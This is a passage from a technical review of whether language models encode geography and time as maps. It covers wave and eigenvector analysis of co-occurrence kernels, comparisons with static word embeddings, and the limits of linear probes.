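The eigenvectors above don't depend on the values 0.5 and 0.2. To see why, take any number n of places evenly spaced round a ring and give the place at x the value cos(kx), where the wave completes a whole number of cycles. Multiplying this list by the matrix replaces the value at x with a sum over all displacements a, which is

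Σ C(|a|) cos(k(x + a)) = cos(kx) · Σ C(|a|) cos(ka).

The equality holds because the kernel gives the displacements a and −a the same weight, so the sine terms cancel. This leaves the original wave times a number that is constant around the ring, so every such wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue λ(k) = Σ C(|a|) cos(ka) measures how much of that wave the kernel contains. The sine with the same k has the same eigenvalue, which is why the waves come in pairs that trace circles. Each circle has radius √(2λ(k)/n). The wave that alternates between neighbouring places has no partner, and its height is √(λ/n), as in the third coordinate of the lake towns. Storan and colleagues extend the argument from rings to other symmetry groups and to the sphere.

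Symmetry alone does not guarantee that the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. If a busy ferry links the opposite shores, the kernel might be 0.6 for opposite towns and only 0.1 for neighbours. The text is as symmetric as before, but the alternating wave now has an eigenvalue of 1.4 and the circle has 0.4. The first principal component would separate North and South from East and West, and would not show the ring. Map-like plots also require co-occurrence to fall with distance smoothly enough for slow waves to have the largest eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues choose kernels that meet this condition.

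The eigenvalues also affect the order in which the embedding learns its components. In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues found that when training starts from very small random vectors, the components appear one after another, those with larger eigenvalues first. A component with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s² is its initial variance. If the lake towns were the whole vocabulary and s² were one millionth, the circle would appear at time 17 and the alternating coordinate at time 61. For most of the time between, the towns would lie on a flat ring, before the saddle formed. If the kernel gives slow waves larger eigenvalues, this simplified form of word2vec should learn a coarse map well before a detailed one.

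### A timeline with ends

The argument above fails for years, which lie on a line rather than a ring. It needs every point to have the same set of displacements to the others, and the first year has nothing before it. Karkada and colleagues nevertheless found an exact solution for one kernel, the exponential C(d) = exp(−d/σ), where σ is the distance over which the kernel falls by a factor of about 2.7. This kernel also describes their Wikipedia counts for years fairly well after they add a constant. They place the years between −1 and 1.

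With enough years on the line, the eigenvectors become smooth functions φ(x) that satisfy

∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x),

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. Differentiating both sides twice and rearranging gives

φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

The solutions are again sines and cosines, even though shifts no longer map the timeline onto itself. Their frequencies differ from those on a ring, where a wave has to join up with itself and so must complete a whole number of cycles. On the timeline, the integral equation instead fixes the ratio of the wave's slope to its height at each end. For sines, this gives tan k = −σk. Centring the embeddings subtracts a constant from each cosine, and the condition for cosines becomes tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). The waves that satisfy these conditions usually do not complete a whole number of cycles.

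The amplitude of each wave is the square root of its eigenvalue, √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so it falls as k increases. If the timeline runs from 1700 to 2020, σ = 1 corresponds to 160 years.

| Principal component | Shape | Cycles along the timeline | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 0.65 | 0.63 | 45% |
| 2 | cosine | 1.05 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 3 | sine | 1.56 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 4 | cosine | 2.02 | 0.22 | 6% |

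For any σ, the first component completes more than half a cycle, so it peaks before the end of the timeline and then declines. In this example it peaks in 1984 and is lower by 2020. A researcher who ordered years by the first component would get the last few decades backwards, yet a straight-line fit from this component to the date would have an R² of 0.95.

Plotting the second component against the first gives an arch, with the middle years at the top and the earliest and latest years at the ends, which curl slightly inwards. Other pairs of components give loops and figures that cross themselves. These are Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Karkada and colleagues found them in Wikipedia embeddings of years. The curves also explain the "ripples" that earlier researchers had seen in three-dimensional plots of years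 and number lines. The two slowest waves produce the broad arch, and the faster, weaker ones add the ripples. At high frequencies, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its number of cycles, so the ripples fade gradually.

Statisticians knew about the arch long before language models existed. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses votes in the United States House of Representatives in 2005. When legislators were placed so that those with similar voting records were close together, they formed a horseshoe. The paper shows that such shapes arise in general when data have a hidden order and the measure of similarity is informative only about near neighbours. A horseshoe of years in a language model is therefore weak evidence for translation symmetry, since it would also appear if similarity fell off at different rates in different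 centuries. The frequencies and relative amplitudes are a stricter test, because the theory predicts a series of them from one number, σ.

The ends of the timeline also complicate shifts. A shift can rotate a sine and cosine pair only if the two have the same frequency, and no two components on the timeline do. The full embedding still has a fixed map for a shift of ten years, because the inner products before centring depend only on the gap between years. But this map has to mix all the components, and if the timeline stops at 2020, there is no year for it to map 2015 to. In an embedding that keeps only a few components, a fixed map can only approximate the shift.

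### Maps with edges

On a flat map, a wave has the form cos(k·x), where k is a vector perpendicular to the crests. If the map had no edges, the calculation for the ring would carry over, and every such wave would be an eigenvector. The kernel again determines each wave's strength. When the kernel depends only on distance, waves with the same wavelength are equally strong, regardless of direction. Rotating or reflecting the map then exchanges waves of equal strength, so the embeddings also undergo a rotation or reflection.

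A kernel can be symmetric under translation without being symmetric under rotation. Suppose co-occurrence fell exponentially with city-block distance, the sum of the east–west and north–south distances. The kernel would still be the same everywhere on the map, but for waves with σ|k| = 2, the eigenvalue of a diagonal wave would be 56% of that of a wave running due east. Comparing the eigenvalues of waves with the same wavelength but different directions would therefore test for rotation symmetry separately from translation symmetry.

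With an exponential kernel that depends on ordinary distance, detail also fades faster on a plane than on a timeline. The eigenvalues on the plane are proportional to (1 + σ²|k|²) to the power −3/2, compared with −1 on a timeline. Halving the wavelength of an already short wave divides its amplitude by about 2.8 on the plane and by about 2 on a timeline. If places and years had the same kind of kernel, fine spatial detail would be harder to find in the embeddings than fine detail about dates.

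Real regions have edges, so no shift maps the United States onto itself. A circular country would still have exact rotational symmetry about its centre. Each of its components would be a wave around the centre, multiplied by a function of distance from the centre. If the kernel falls steadily with distance, the leading pair should complete a single cycle around the centre, with one component rising from west to east and the other from south to north, much like slightly bent coordinates. The wave view and the coordinate view therefore predict roughly the same two strongest geographic components in a bounded region, and differ mainly on whether a series of weaker waves follows.

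The United States has no such symmetry either, so Karkada and colleagues calculated its components numerically. They took the centres of the 48 contiguous states, assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, and computed the eigenvectors. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country and resemble the leading geographic components of word embeddings and of the language model Gemma 2 2B, though they are not exact plane waves. The distance formula multiplies the squared difference in longitude by 0.78, the length of a degree of longitude relative to a degree of latitude, when it should use the square of that ratio, 0.61. This stretches the country by about 13% from east to west, which hardly matters here because Karkada and colleagues compare the components by eye.

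They also computed embeddings for square grids of points with open edges. On a 31 by 31 grid, cross-sections of the embedded sheet have the same horseshoe shape as the timeline. The embedding reproduces the middle of the grid faithfully and distorts the edges. If the same holds for a country, errors in a map drawn from a few leading components should be concentrated along coasts and borders, even if the text described all regions in the same way.

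### What the proofs assume

The exact results for rings and timelines require evenly spaced positions, which months and years have but cities don't. Uneven spacing doesn't change the inner products between embeddings, since each depends only on its own pair of places. It does change the principal components, which depend on all the places a researcher includes. If most of the cities were European, the leading components would mostly describe differences within Europe, so two studies with different lists of cities could find different waves in the same model.

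The simplest version of the theory also requires that M\* has no negative eigenvalues. This condition fails if the lake kernel is changed to 0.6 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposite towns, because the alternating wave then has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.1. No four vectors can have these inner products, since the vector North − East + South − West would have a negative squared length. In the Wikipedia data of Karkada and colleagues, M\* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

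Ordinary word2vec partly avoids this problem because it learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Karkada and colleagues show that, from a suitable starting point, the word vectors then behave as if every negative eigenvalue had its sign reversed. The waves survive if the positive and negative parts of M\* each depend only on distance. But their amplitudes come from the combined kernel, whereas the researchers fitted a kernel to the raw counts. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually get the overall scale of the amplitudes wrong, although the frequencies and relative amplitudes come out right.

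The assumption of a large embedding dimension is less realistic. The inner products of the embeddings equal the entries of M\* only if the embeddings have as many dimensions as M\* has nonzero eigenvalues, which is thousands for a real vocabulary. A smaller embedding keeps only the strongest eigenvectors of the whole vocabulary, and the argument so far does not guarantee that these include waves over the map.

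Karkada and colleagues address this with a model in which many words share a hidden position. They work it out for the seasons, where "ski" belongs to winter and "beach" to summer, and suggest that geography works similarly. Each word i has a position tᵢ, and text about position t contains the word with probability P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where the function g is the same for all words and largest at zero. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over all positions gives

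P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of g(t − tᵢ)g(t − tⱼ). The symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be a separate assumption. Every word with a position also adds to the same waves, so the eigenvalues of these waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. With enough of them, the slow waves are among the strongest eigenvectors in the vocabulary, and even a fairly small embedding retains them. Deleting a few entries of the table, such as those for pairs of months, then has little effect.

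For places, this model requires writers to cover all positions evenly, which they don't. If two words appear only in texts about one small area, doubling the amount of text about that area doubles the probability of each word and of the pair. P(i)P(j) then quadruples while P(i,j) doubles, so the ratio that defines M\* halves. Dividing by P(i)P(j) cancels the popularity of individual names but not the amount of writing about a region. Strictly local names in a heavily covered region should therefore have weaker associations than names the same distance apart in a neglected region.

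Places also differ in ways unrelated to position. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) analyses co-occurrence for words with several two-valued attributes, such as singular and plural. The strongest eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix correspond to single attributes and weaker ones to products of attributes, which accounts for the parallelograms behind word analogies. Karkada and colleagues combine such attributes with a position on a ring. If attributes and position influence co-occurrence independently, their effects on log(P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)) add up, and the waves and the attributes occupy perpendicular parts of the embedding. This independence is plausible for the month of the year and grammatical number, but much less plausible for a city's location and its language, climate or country.

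### From word embeddings to transformers

These proofs cover only static embeddings, not transformers, the models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed. For transformers, Karkada and colleagues rely on the resemblance between the predicted and measured shapes, and on earlier findings that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex ones. They also describe an effect that a static theory can't explain. When the prompt is only a month's name, "May" sits away from the circle formed by the other months, because the word has other meanings. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer.

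A proof by Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, comes closer to how transformers learn. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with an output vector for that token. Du and colleagues ignore the earlier layers and treat the final activations and output vectors as free variables, subject to a limit on their total squared length. They then ask which values best predict the next token.

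Suppose a prompt asks when a project that starts on Monday will finish, and changing the starting day shifts the probabilities of all the answers by the same number of days. Du and colleagues prove that, in the best solution, the score of an answer depends only on the number of days between it and the start. The inner products among the seven activations, and among the seven output vectors, also depend only on how far apart the days are around the week. Both sets of vectors therefore consist of waves, by the calculation for the ring. The proof requires that the vectors have at least as many entries as there are candidate tokens, which is easily true for weekdays, and that the best solution reaches the length limit. In the open model Mistral-7B, the output vectors for words with a cyclic order show roughly this pattern.

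A map can appear only if the statistics differ between nearby and distant places. If the candidate answers are completely interchangeable, as colours might be in a question about someone's favourite, the same method gives output vectors that are all equally far apart. The lake towns would also be equally far apart if the kernel were 0.4 for both neighbouring and opposite towns. The three eigenvalues left after centring would all be 0.6, and the towns would form a regular tetrahedron, which doesn't show their order.

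This result doesn't fully explain geographic representations. It requires an exact symmetry among the tokens, which the days of the week have but cities on a map don't. It also concerns the last layer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark took their main scores from a layer 60% of the way through the model. The proof treats the activations as free variables, so it doesn't show that the lower layers can produce them.

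The mathematics of M\* does not by itself favour maps over hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same matrix and eigenvectors but measures the distance between two words along the branches of a tree of categories. This produces a hierarchy in which additional dimensions add progressively finer structure. Places have both kinds of distance. Lyon is much closer to Geneva than to Lille on the map, but it is closer to Lille in a tree of countries and continents.

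## The view that models hold regional associations and not a map

The third view is that models represent a hierarchy of countries and continents but not a map. On this view, a model learns to associate both Lyon and Lille with France, the euro and the French language, but the positions a probe outputs come only from the known coordinates a researcher fits it to.

Much of the evidence for this view consists of maps that researchers drew without a large language model, some long before such models existed.

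### Maps from newspapers and novels

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, drew a map of 50 large American cities from newspaper text. They took samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. They compressed these counts to 300 numbers per word with latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of word2vec. They then computed the cosine between every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together.

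This procedure used no real coordinates until the end, when Louwerse and Zwaan moved, turned and stretched the resulting plane to fit the true map. The correlation between the two was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Twenty-eight students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet averaged 0.56. *The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) reports 0.57 for cities in China from Chinese books, and 0.53 for cities in the Middle East from Arabic books and news. Random pairings of cities and positions gave 0.13.

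Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often the city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The map from these counts had a correlation of 0.32.

A map made this way has no orientation. Louwerse and Zwaan point out that their method can't distinguish the true map from one with east and west swapped. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using the compass words. They scored 25 European capitals by the cosine of each city's vector with "North" minus its cosine with "South", and did the same for "East" and "West". Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in the north-south score, and true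 longitude accounted for 10% of the variation in the east-west score.

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of names can predict the locations of even fictional cities, using the text of *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* and Tolkien's map of Middle-earth. When asked to place the cities, people who had read the books and people who had memorised the map gave very similar answers, but the co-occurrences predicted the readers' answers better than those of the people who had memorised the map.

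Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the correlation for the American cities above 0.6 for all three newspapers, partly by leaving out short articles. They then tried a method closer to a probe, for which they looked up the true coordinates of 1,283 other American towns and cities. For each of the 50 cities, they found the places most strongly associated with it in web text, dropped any more than 600 miles from the rest, and averaged the coordinates of the remaining places. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many neighbours they used. They took only the associations from the text, since they had looked up all the coordinates they averaged.

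Accounts differ on which associations matter. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020) experimentally controlled the co-occurrences in a text and found that traditional models of word meaning reproduce a map only if the place names themselves occur together. This is in tension with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which deleting the direct counts of place names occurring together makes little difference because so many other words share the hidden position.

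### The same places with static embeddings

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made the first systematic comparison of geographic information in transformers and static embeddings, and found no consistent advantage for the transformers. It trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the representations of word2vec and three families of early transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, good enough to find the right continent but little more. With linear probes, the error was lower than that of a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates by 50% for word2vec, 56% for the larger BERT and 36% for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec did best.

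The vectors captured relations between neighbours better. A classifier given the vectors of two countries could tell whether they shared a border more than 80% of the time, against about 50% by chance. In word2vec, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 between two cities in the same country and 0.24 between two in different countries. This is roughly what one would expect if the vectors recorded which places belong together but only a vague layout of the world.

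Llama-2 was far more accurate, which raised the question of whether it had learned something different in kind. Barenholtz tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, using the same split between fitting and test data and the same kind of probe. He replaced the activations with static embeddings, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. The R² for coordinates was 0.50 with GloVe (vectors computed from co-occurrence counts), 0.56 with word2vec, and 0.59 with fastText, which also uses parts of words. For the year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42, and 0.57, respectively. The published scores for Llama-2-7B are 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for the year of death.

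These averages are a weak baseline. Garg's predictions from spelling alone scored 0.61 on the world places, so a score in the 0.50s doesn't require knowledge of what a name refers to. An averaged vector also can't separate places that share a name, such as Birmingham in England and Birmingham in Alabama.

Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a static vector for each Wikipedia entity as well as for each word, so the two Birminghams have different vectors. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector. These places and figures are easier than the rest for every method.

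| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

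The paper's central result is that the entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and have an R² statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's on years of death.

On places, however, whether the entity vectors match Pythia depends on the measure. Both have about the same R², and so about the same mean squared error, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. Pythia must therefore place most names much more accurately but miss a few by enormous distances. A likely cause of these misses is that a name is confused with another place, which can't happen with the entity vectors because each is already linked to the right entity.

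### Words that vary from east to west

Barenholtz also looked for the associations that a probe on static vectors might be using. For each of 15,923 frequent words, he computed the cosine between the word's GloVe vector and the vector of every place name, then correlated these cosines with the places' latitude and longitude. He left out country names, other geographic terms and words that were common in place names.

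The words for longitude are the easiest to interpret. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", and names of western places are closer to "UCLA", "Purdue" and "Anaheim". English text about India or Kenya tends to follow British conventions, unlike text about Ohio, so spelling alone helps separate the Americas from much of the rest of the world. Names of southern places are closer to "Mozambican", "Australians" and "dengue". Names of northern places are closer to "theorem", "Xerox" and the surname of an American politician, a mixture that Barenholtz doesn't try to explain. The strongest of these correlations is about 0.45.

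In an earlier version of the paper, which used about a hundred large cities, the cosine similarity of a city's vector with "cold" minus its similarity with "warm" correlated with latitude at 0.61. Probes failed to predict population or income per head in the same small sample, so a ridge regression on word vectors doesn't recover every fact about a city.

No single group of words accounts for most of the signal. When Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions that best captured country names from the place vectors, R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from a baseline of 0.47. Removing the dimensions for comparable random words lowered it by 0.032. Region and climate terms also mattered more for latitude than random words did, but words for compass directions did not.

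### What a country label is worth

The coordinates of places vary mostly between countries. Barenholtz assigned each test place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country, and this scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Even the probe on Llama-2-70B, at 0.91, does worse than this method, which puts Miami and Seattle at the same point.

A linear probe can use country labels in the same way. Suppose an activation had one direction for each country, with the value 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The best weight on each direction would be the average latitude of that country's places in the fitting data. France could be no nearer to Spain than to Japan in activation space, and the probe would still score about 0.96, because all the information about where the countries are would be in its weights.

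A high R² therefore can't show that a model has a map. Barenholtz instead looked at the order of places within countries. He subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what remained. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B. It was 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe, so a probe on GloVe can hardly tell the north of a country from the south.

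Llama-2's lead is larger within continents, where the correlation for latitude is 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. But the country oracle reaches 0.92 there, so most of this lead could come from identifying the country correctly. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all ordering within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of that gain comes from using the true country labels, which corrects predictions the probe had put in the wrong country.

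For historical figures, grouping by century explains more of the variation than grouping by country does for places. A predictor given only the century in which someone died has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within centuries, the correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2-7B and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the advantage of language models comes mostly from coarse sorting, by century as well as by country.

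### How well a blurred map would do

Poor ordering within groups isn't enough to establish this conclusion, because a map or timeline with large random errors would also put items that are close together in the wrong order. A century is a small part of a list that covers almost 2,800 years, so nearly all the variance must lie between centuries, whatever the model has learned.

One can estimate what to expect from a blurred map. Suppose a probe reads a true map or timeline with random errors that are equally large everywhere, and let w be the share of the variance that lies within groups. With the total variance set to 1, a least-squares prediction is R² times the true value plus noise of variance R²(1 − R²). The correlation within groups should then be

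r = √(w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²)).

Barenholtz's figures give w = 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. The table shows his measured correlations, with the values expected from a blurred map or timeline in brackets.

| | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.06) |
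| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.12 (0.32) | 0.10 (0.10) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.12 (0.12) |

The correlations measured for historical figures' years of death are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce. They are therefore not evidence that the models sort people into centuries, and they leave the question open.

The result on places is more informative because all the correlations fall short of what a blurred map would give, which suggests that the probes rely on countries to some extent. GloVe's correlations are only about a third of the expected value, while Llama-2's are about three quarters for latitude and just over half for longitude. The formula is only a rough guide, since real errors differ from region to region, but the comparison suggests that regional association describes GloVe better than it describes Llama-2.

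### What remains without the countries

A probe fitted to the whole world is poorly suited to finding order within countries, because getting the countries right reduces its error far more. Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe fitted to what was left could not predict coordinates overall (R² of 0.01 or less), as expected. But within countries, its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and with longitude at 0.53 for Llama-2-7B, and at 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia, much higher than the original probes' predictions did. Llama-2's activations thus contain considerable information about where in a country a place lies, most of which the original probe did not use.

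This is the paper's best evidence against the strongest form of the regional view, that models hold only country labels. Static embeddings don't account for most of the within-country detail either. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

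For dates, the same procedure left a correlation of only 0.13 within centuries, and removing the static part as well reduced it to 0.03.

A defender of the regional view can answer that countries have regions too, and Modell's results suggest that Llama-2-7B encodes individual American states. A probe that has learned the average latitudes of states such as Texas and Minnesota will order American places by latitude fairly well without a continuous map. This answer works, but as the regions it relies on get smaller, it differs less from Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture of a hierarchical mesh. The two views then disagree only about whether neighbouring regions have similar encodings or their arrangement exists solely in the probe's weights. The most direct way to decide is to test a probe on places in regions left out of its training data, and Barenholtz found that neither static embeddings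 nor transformers predicted left-out continents well.

Llama-2's median error on places is less than a third of that of the entity vectors, which is another point in favour of the transformers. Llama-2 also has to identify which entity a name refers to, while the entity vectors are already tied to specific entities and come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the places and figures. Barenholtz accepts this and calls the entity vectors an existence proof, not a fair competitor. The processing inside the transformers clearly contributes something, since averaging Llama-2's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. Combining the pieces of a name therefore doesn't fully explain the rise to 0.88.

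Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even for names left out of the fitting, is as compatible with associations between words as with an internal model of the world. He does not claim that language models lack such internal models. He recommends that researchers routinely test static embeddings on the same items and report whether a language model's advantage is a finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure. He notes that Llama-2-7B was the largest transformer he tested, and that larger ones may hold more than coarse groups.

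The success of static embeddings can also support the opposite conclusion. In the comments on *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a post about probes on Llama-3, one reader suspected that simple association models would give a similar picture. Another, gwern, replied that people have known this about word embeddings from the start. In gwern's view, one could argue that word2vec obviously has no world model, so a map in a language model proves little, but one could equally conclude that word2vec has learned part of a world model.

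Karkada and colleagues' theory fits the second reading, since it predicts a map in static embeddings. Barenholtz's comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that a map requires a transformer, but not against the wave account. A co-occurrence kernel that drops at national borders would be evidence against the wave account, for example if Lyon occurred much more often with Lille than with Geneva, even though Geneva is closer.

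## What a linear probe can and cannot tell apart

A linear probe can score well on stored coordinates, waves or regional labels. For waves, one can calculate exactly how well.

### How straight a wave can look

Suppose places lie evenly along a line from x = −1 to x = 1, and an activation carries only one number about position, sin(kx). The best linear probe multiplies this number by a constant. Its R² is the squared correlation between x and sin(kx),

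R² = (∫ x sin(kx) dx)² / (∫ x² dx · ∫ sin²(kx) dx),

where every integral runs from −1 to 1. The three integrals are

- ∫ x sin(kx) dx = 2(sin k − k cos k)/k²
- ∫ x² dx = 2/3
- ∫ sin²(kx) dx = 1 − sin(2k)/(2k).

If k = π/2, the sine rises from its lowest value at one end of the line to its highest at the other. The integrals are then 8/π², 2/3 and 1, so R² = 96/π⁴ = 0.986. If k = π, the sine completes a full cycle along the line, the first integral becomes 2/π, and R² falls to 6/π² = 0.61.

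The slowest wave for the exponential kernel on a timeline lies between these two cases, because its k satisfies tan k = −σk. For σ = 1, k = 2.03 and R² = 0.953. A kernel that falls off four times as fast gives k = 2.57 and R² = 0.85.

Adding higher-frequency waves helps a linear probe much more on a timeline with ends than on a ring cut open, such as the days of the year counted from January to December.

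| Sine waves available | Ring cut open | Timeline with ends, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.997 |

On the ring, every wave has the same value on both sides of the cut, while x jumps from 1 to −1 there. A sum of waves therefore converges slowly to x, with the n-th sine adding 6/(π²n²) to R². The cosines add nothing on either the ring or the timeline, because they are symmetric about the middle and x is antisymmetric. On the timeline, where sines and cosines alternate, R² should therefore rise with the first, third and fifth components and stay flat at the second and fourth.

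These numbers weaken Gurnee and Tegmark's argument from nonlinear probes, which improved R² by at most 0.02. If the encoding were the half-cycle sine, even a perfect nonlinear probe could improve R² by only 0.014. Their test can rule out strongly curved encodings that a linear probe fits poorly, but not slow waves such as this one.

### The decoding theorem

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for maps of any dimension. They assume evenly spaced places on a map that wraps around in every direction, so that its left edge joins its right edge and its top joins its bottom. They also assume that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Let ε² be the smallest possible mean squared error of a linear probe on the r strongest components, divided by the variance of the positions, so that ε² = 1 − R². With many places on a D-dimensional map,

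ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2),

where V is 2 for a timeline and π for a flat map. The bound shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), so as 1/r on a timeline and as 1/√r on a map.

A linear probe can give each component any weight, so the amplitudes of the waves don't affect how accurately the best probe can recover x. The best probe sums the terms of the Fourier series of x for which waves are available, and its error is the sum of the missing terms.

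Maps need more components than timelines because most waves on a map don't help with any one coordinate. Only waves that run exactly north–south help with latitude on this kind of map, and a diagonal wave helps with neither latitude nor longitude. The number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency, but the number of useful ones grows only in proportion to it. The bound guarantees an R² of 0.9 with about 14 components on a timeline and about 145 on a map. But real regions have edges and may need far fewer. If the two leading components on a square map were half-cycle sines, one in each direction, they would be enough for an R² of 0.986.

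The theorem also leaves out noise. In a real model, a weak wave may be lost among everything else an activation encodes, and a penalty on large weights limits how much the probe can amplify it. High accuracy from a probe on a few components is therefore easier to explain by slow waves than by a long series of weak ones.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theorem on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. For each number of components, they fitted a probe without a penalty to 60 randomly chosen years, tested it on the other 60, and repeated this 100 times. The error on the test years at first fell at about the predicted rate as they added components, but it rose to a sharp peak as the number of components approached 60.

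This peak is a known effect in regression, called double descent, and isn't specific to time. With 60 components and 60 years, the probe has just enough weights to match every year in the fitting data exactly, including the quirks of each year's vector. Matching those quirks can require very large weights on weak components, which ruin the predictions for other years. With more than 60 components, many sets of weights fit exactly, the method picks the smallest, and the test error falls again. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak. Gurnee and Tegmark used such a penalty and had far more names than weights, so this problem shouldn't affect their scores.

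The test gives the wave account only limited support. The theorem applies to maps that wrap around, but the years have a beginning and an end. On an ideal timeline with an exponential kernel, the contribution of the n-th sine shrinks as 1/n⁴, so the error should fall roughly as 1/r³, much faster than 1/r. A slower decline in real embeddings suggests that something other than missing waves limits the accuracy, perhaps noise or the particular events of each year.

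### Predicting the activation from the place

A wave code has additional, curved components that a coordinate code lacks, so looking for them is a better way to tell the two codes apart. A probe can predict latitude while using almost none of them.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose reversing the probe, so that a linear formula predicts the activation from the coordinates. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the formula explains, and call it reverse predictivity. The score is 1 for a pure coordinate code and low when the coordinates are only a small part of a large curved structure, even if the ordinary probe is perfect.

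They checked this in a simulation with known positions. They drew points from a square, turned each into 256 random cosine waves, and passed these through a small neural network. When the network's weights were random and untrained, a linear probe could recover the positions almost perfectly from about 100 hidden units, but the reverse score levelled off near 0.2. They then trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to report the positions. The reverse score was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although ordinary probes scored 1.00 in both cases.

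The untrained network's result doesn't mean that Llama-2's scores could arise by chance. That network received the positions as input, whereas an untrained language model has no information about where Lyon is. Still, in Llama-2 as in the untrained network, a linear readout reveals little about the shape of an encoding once the information is there.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the method to image models, not language models. On drawings of people and animals in known positions, an ordinary probe on DINOv3 had an average R² of 0.88, but the reverse score was 0.18. In the DINOv3 family, ordinary R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest version to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Position was easier to read from the larger models, but it accounted for a smaller share of their activations. If language models behave similarly, the higher scores of the larger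 Llama-2 models don't imply that the map is more prominent in them.

Kutluozen and colleagues say that their tests also apply to probes for space and time. They caution that an encoding that follows position faithfully along a curve would score low too. For the timeline with σ = 1, the reverse score works out to 0.43, because the first component holds 45% of the variance and is 95% linear in the date, and the later components add almost nothing. A coordinate code would score 1.

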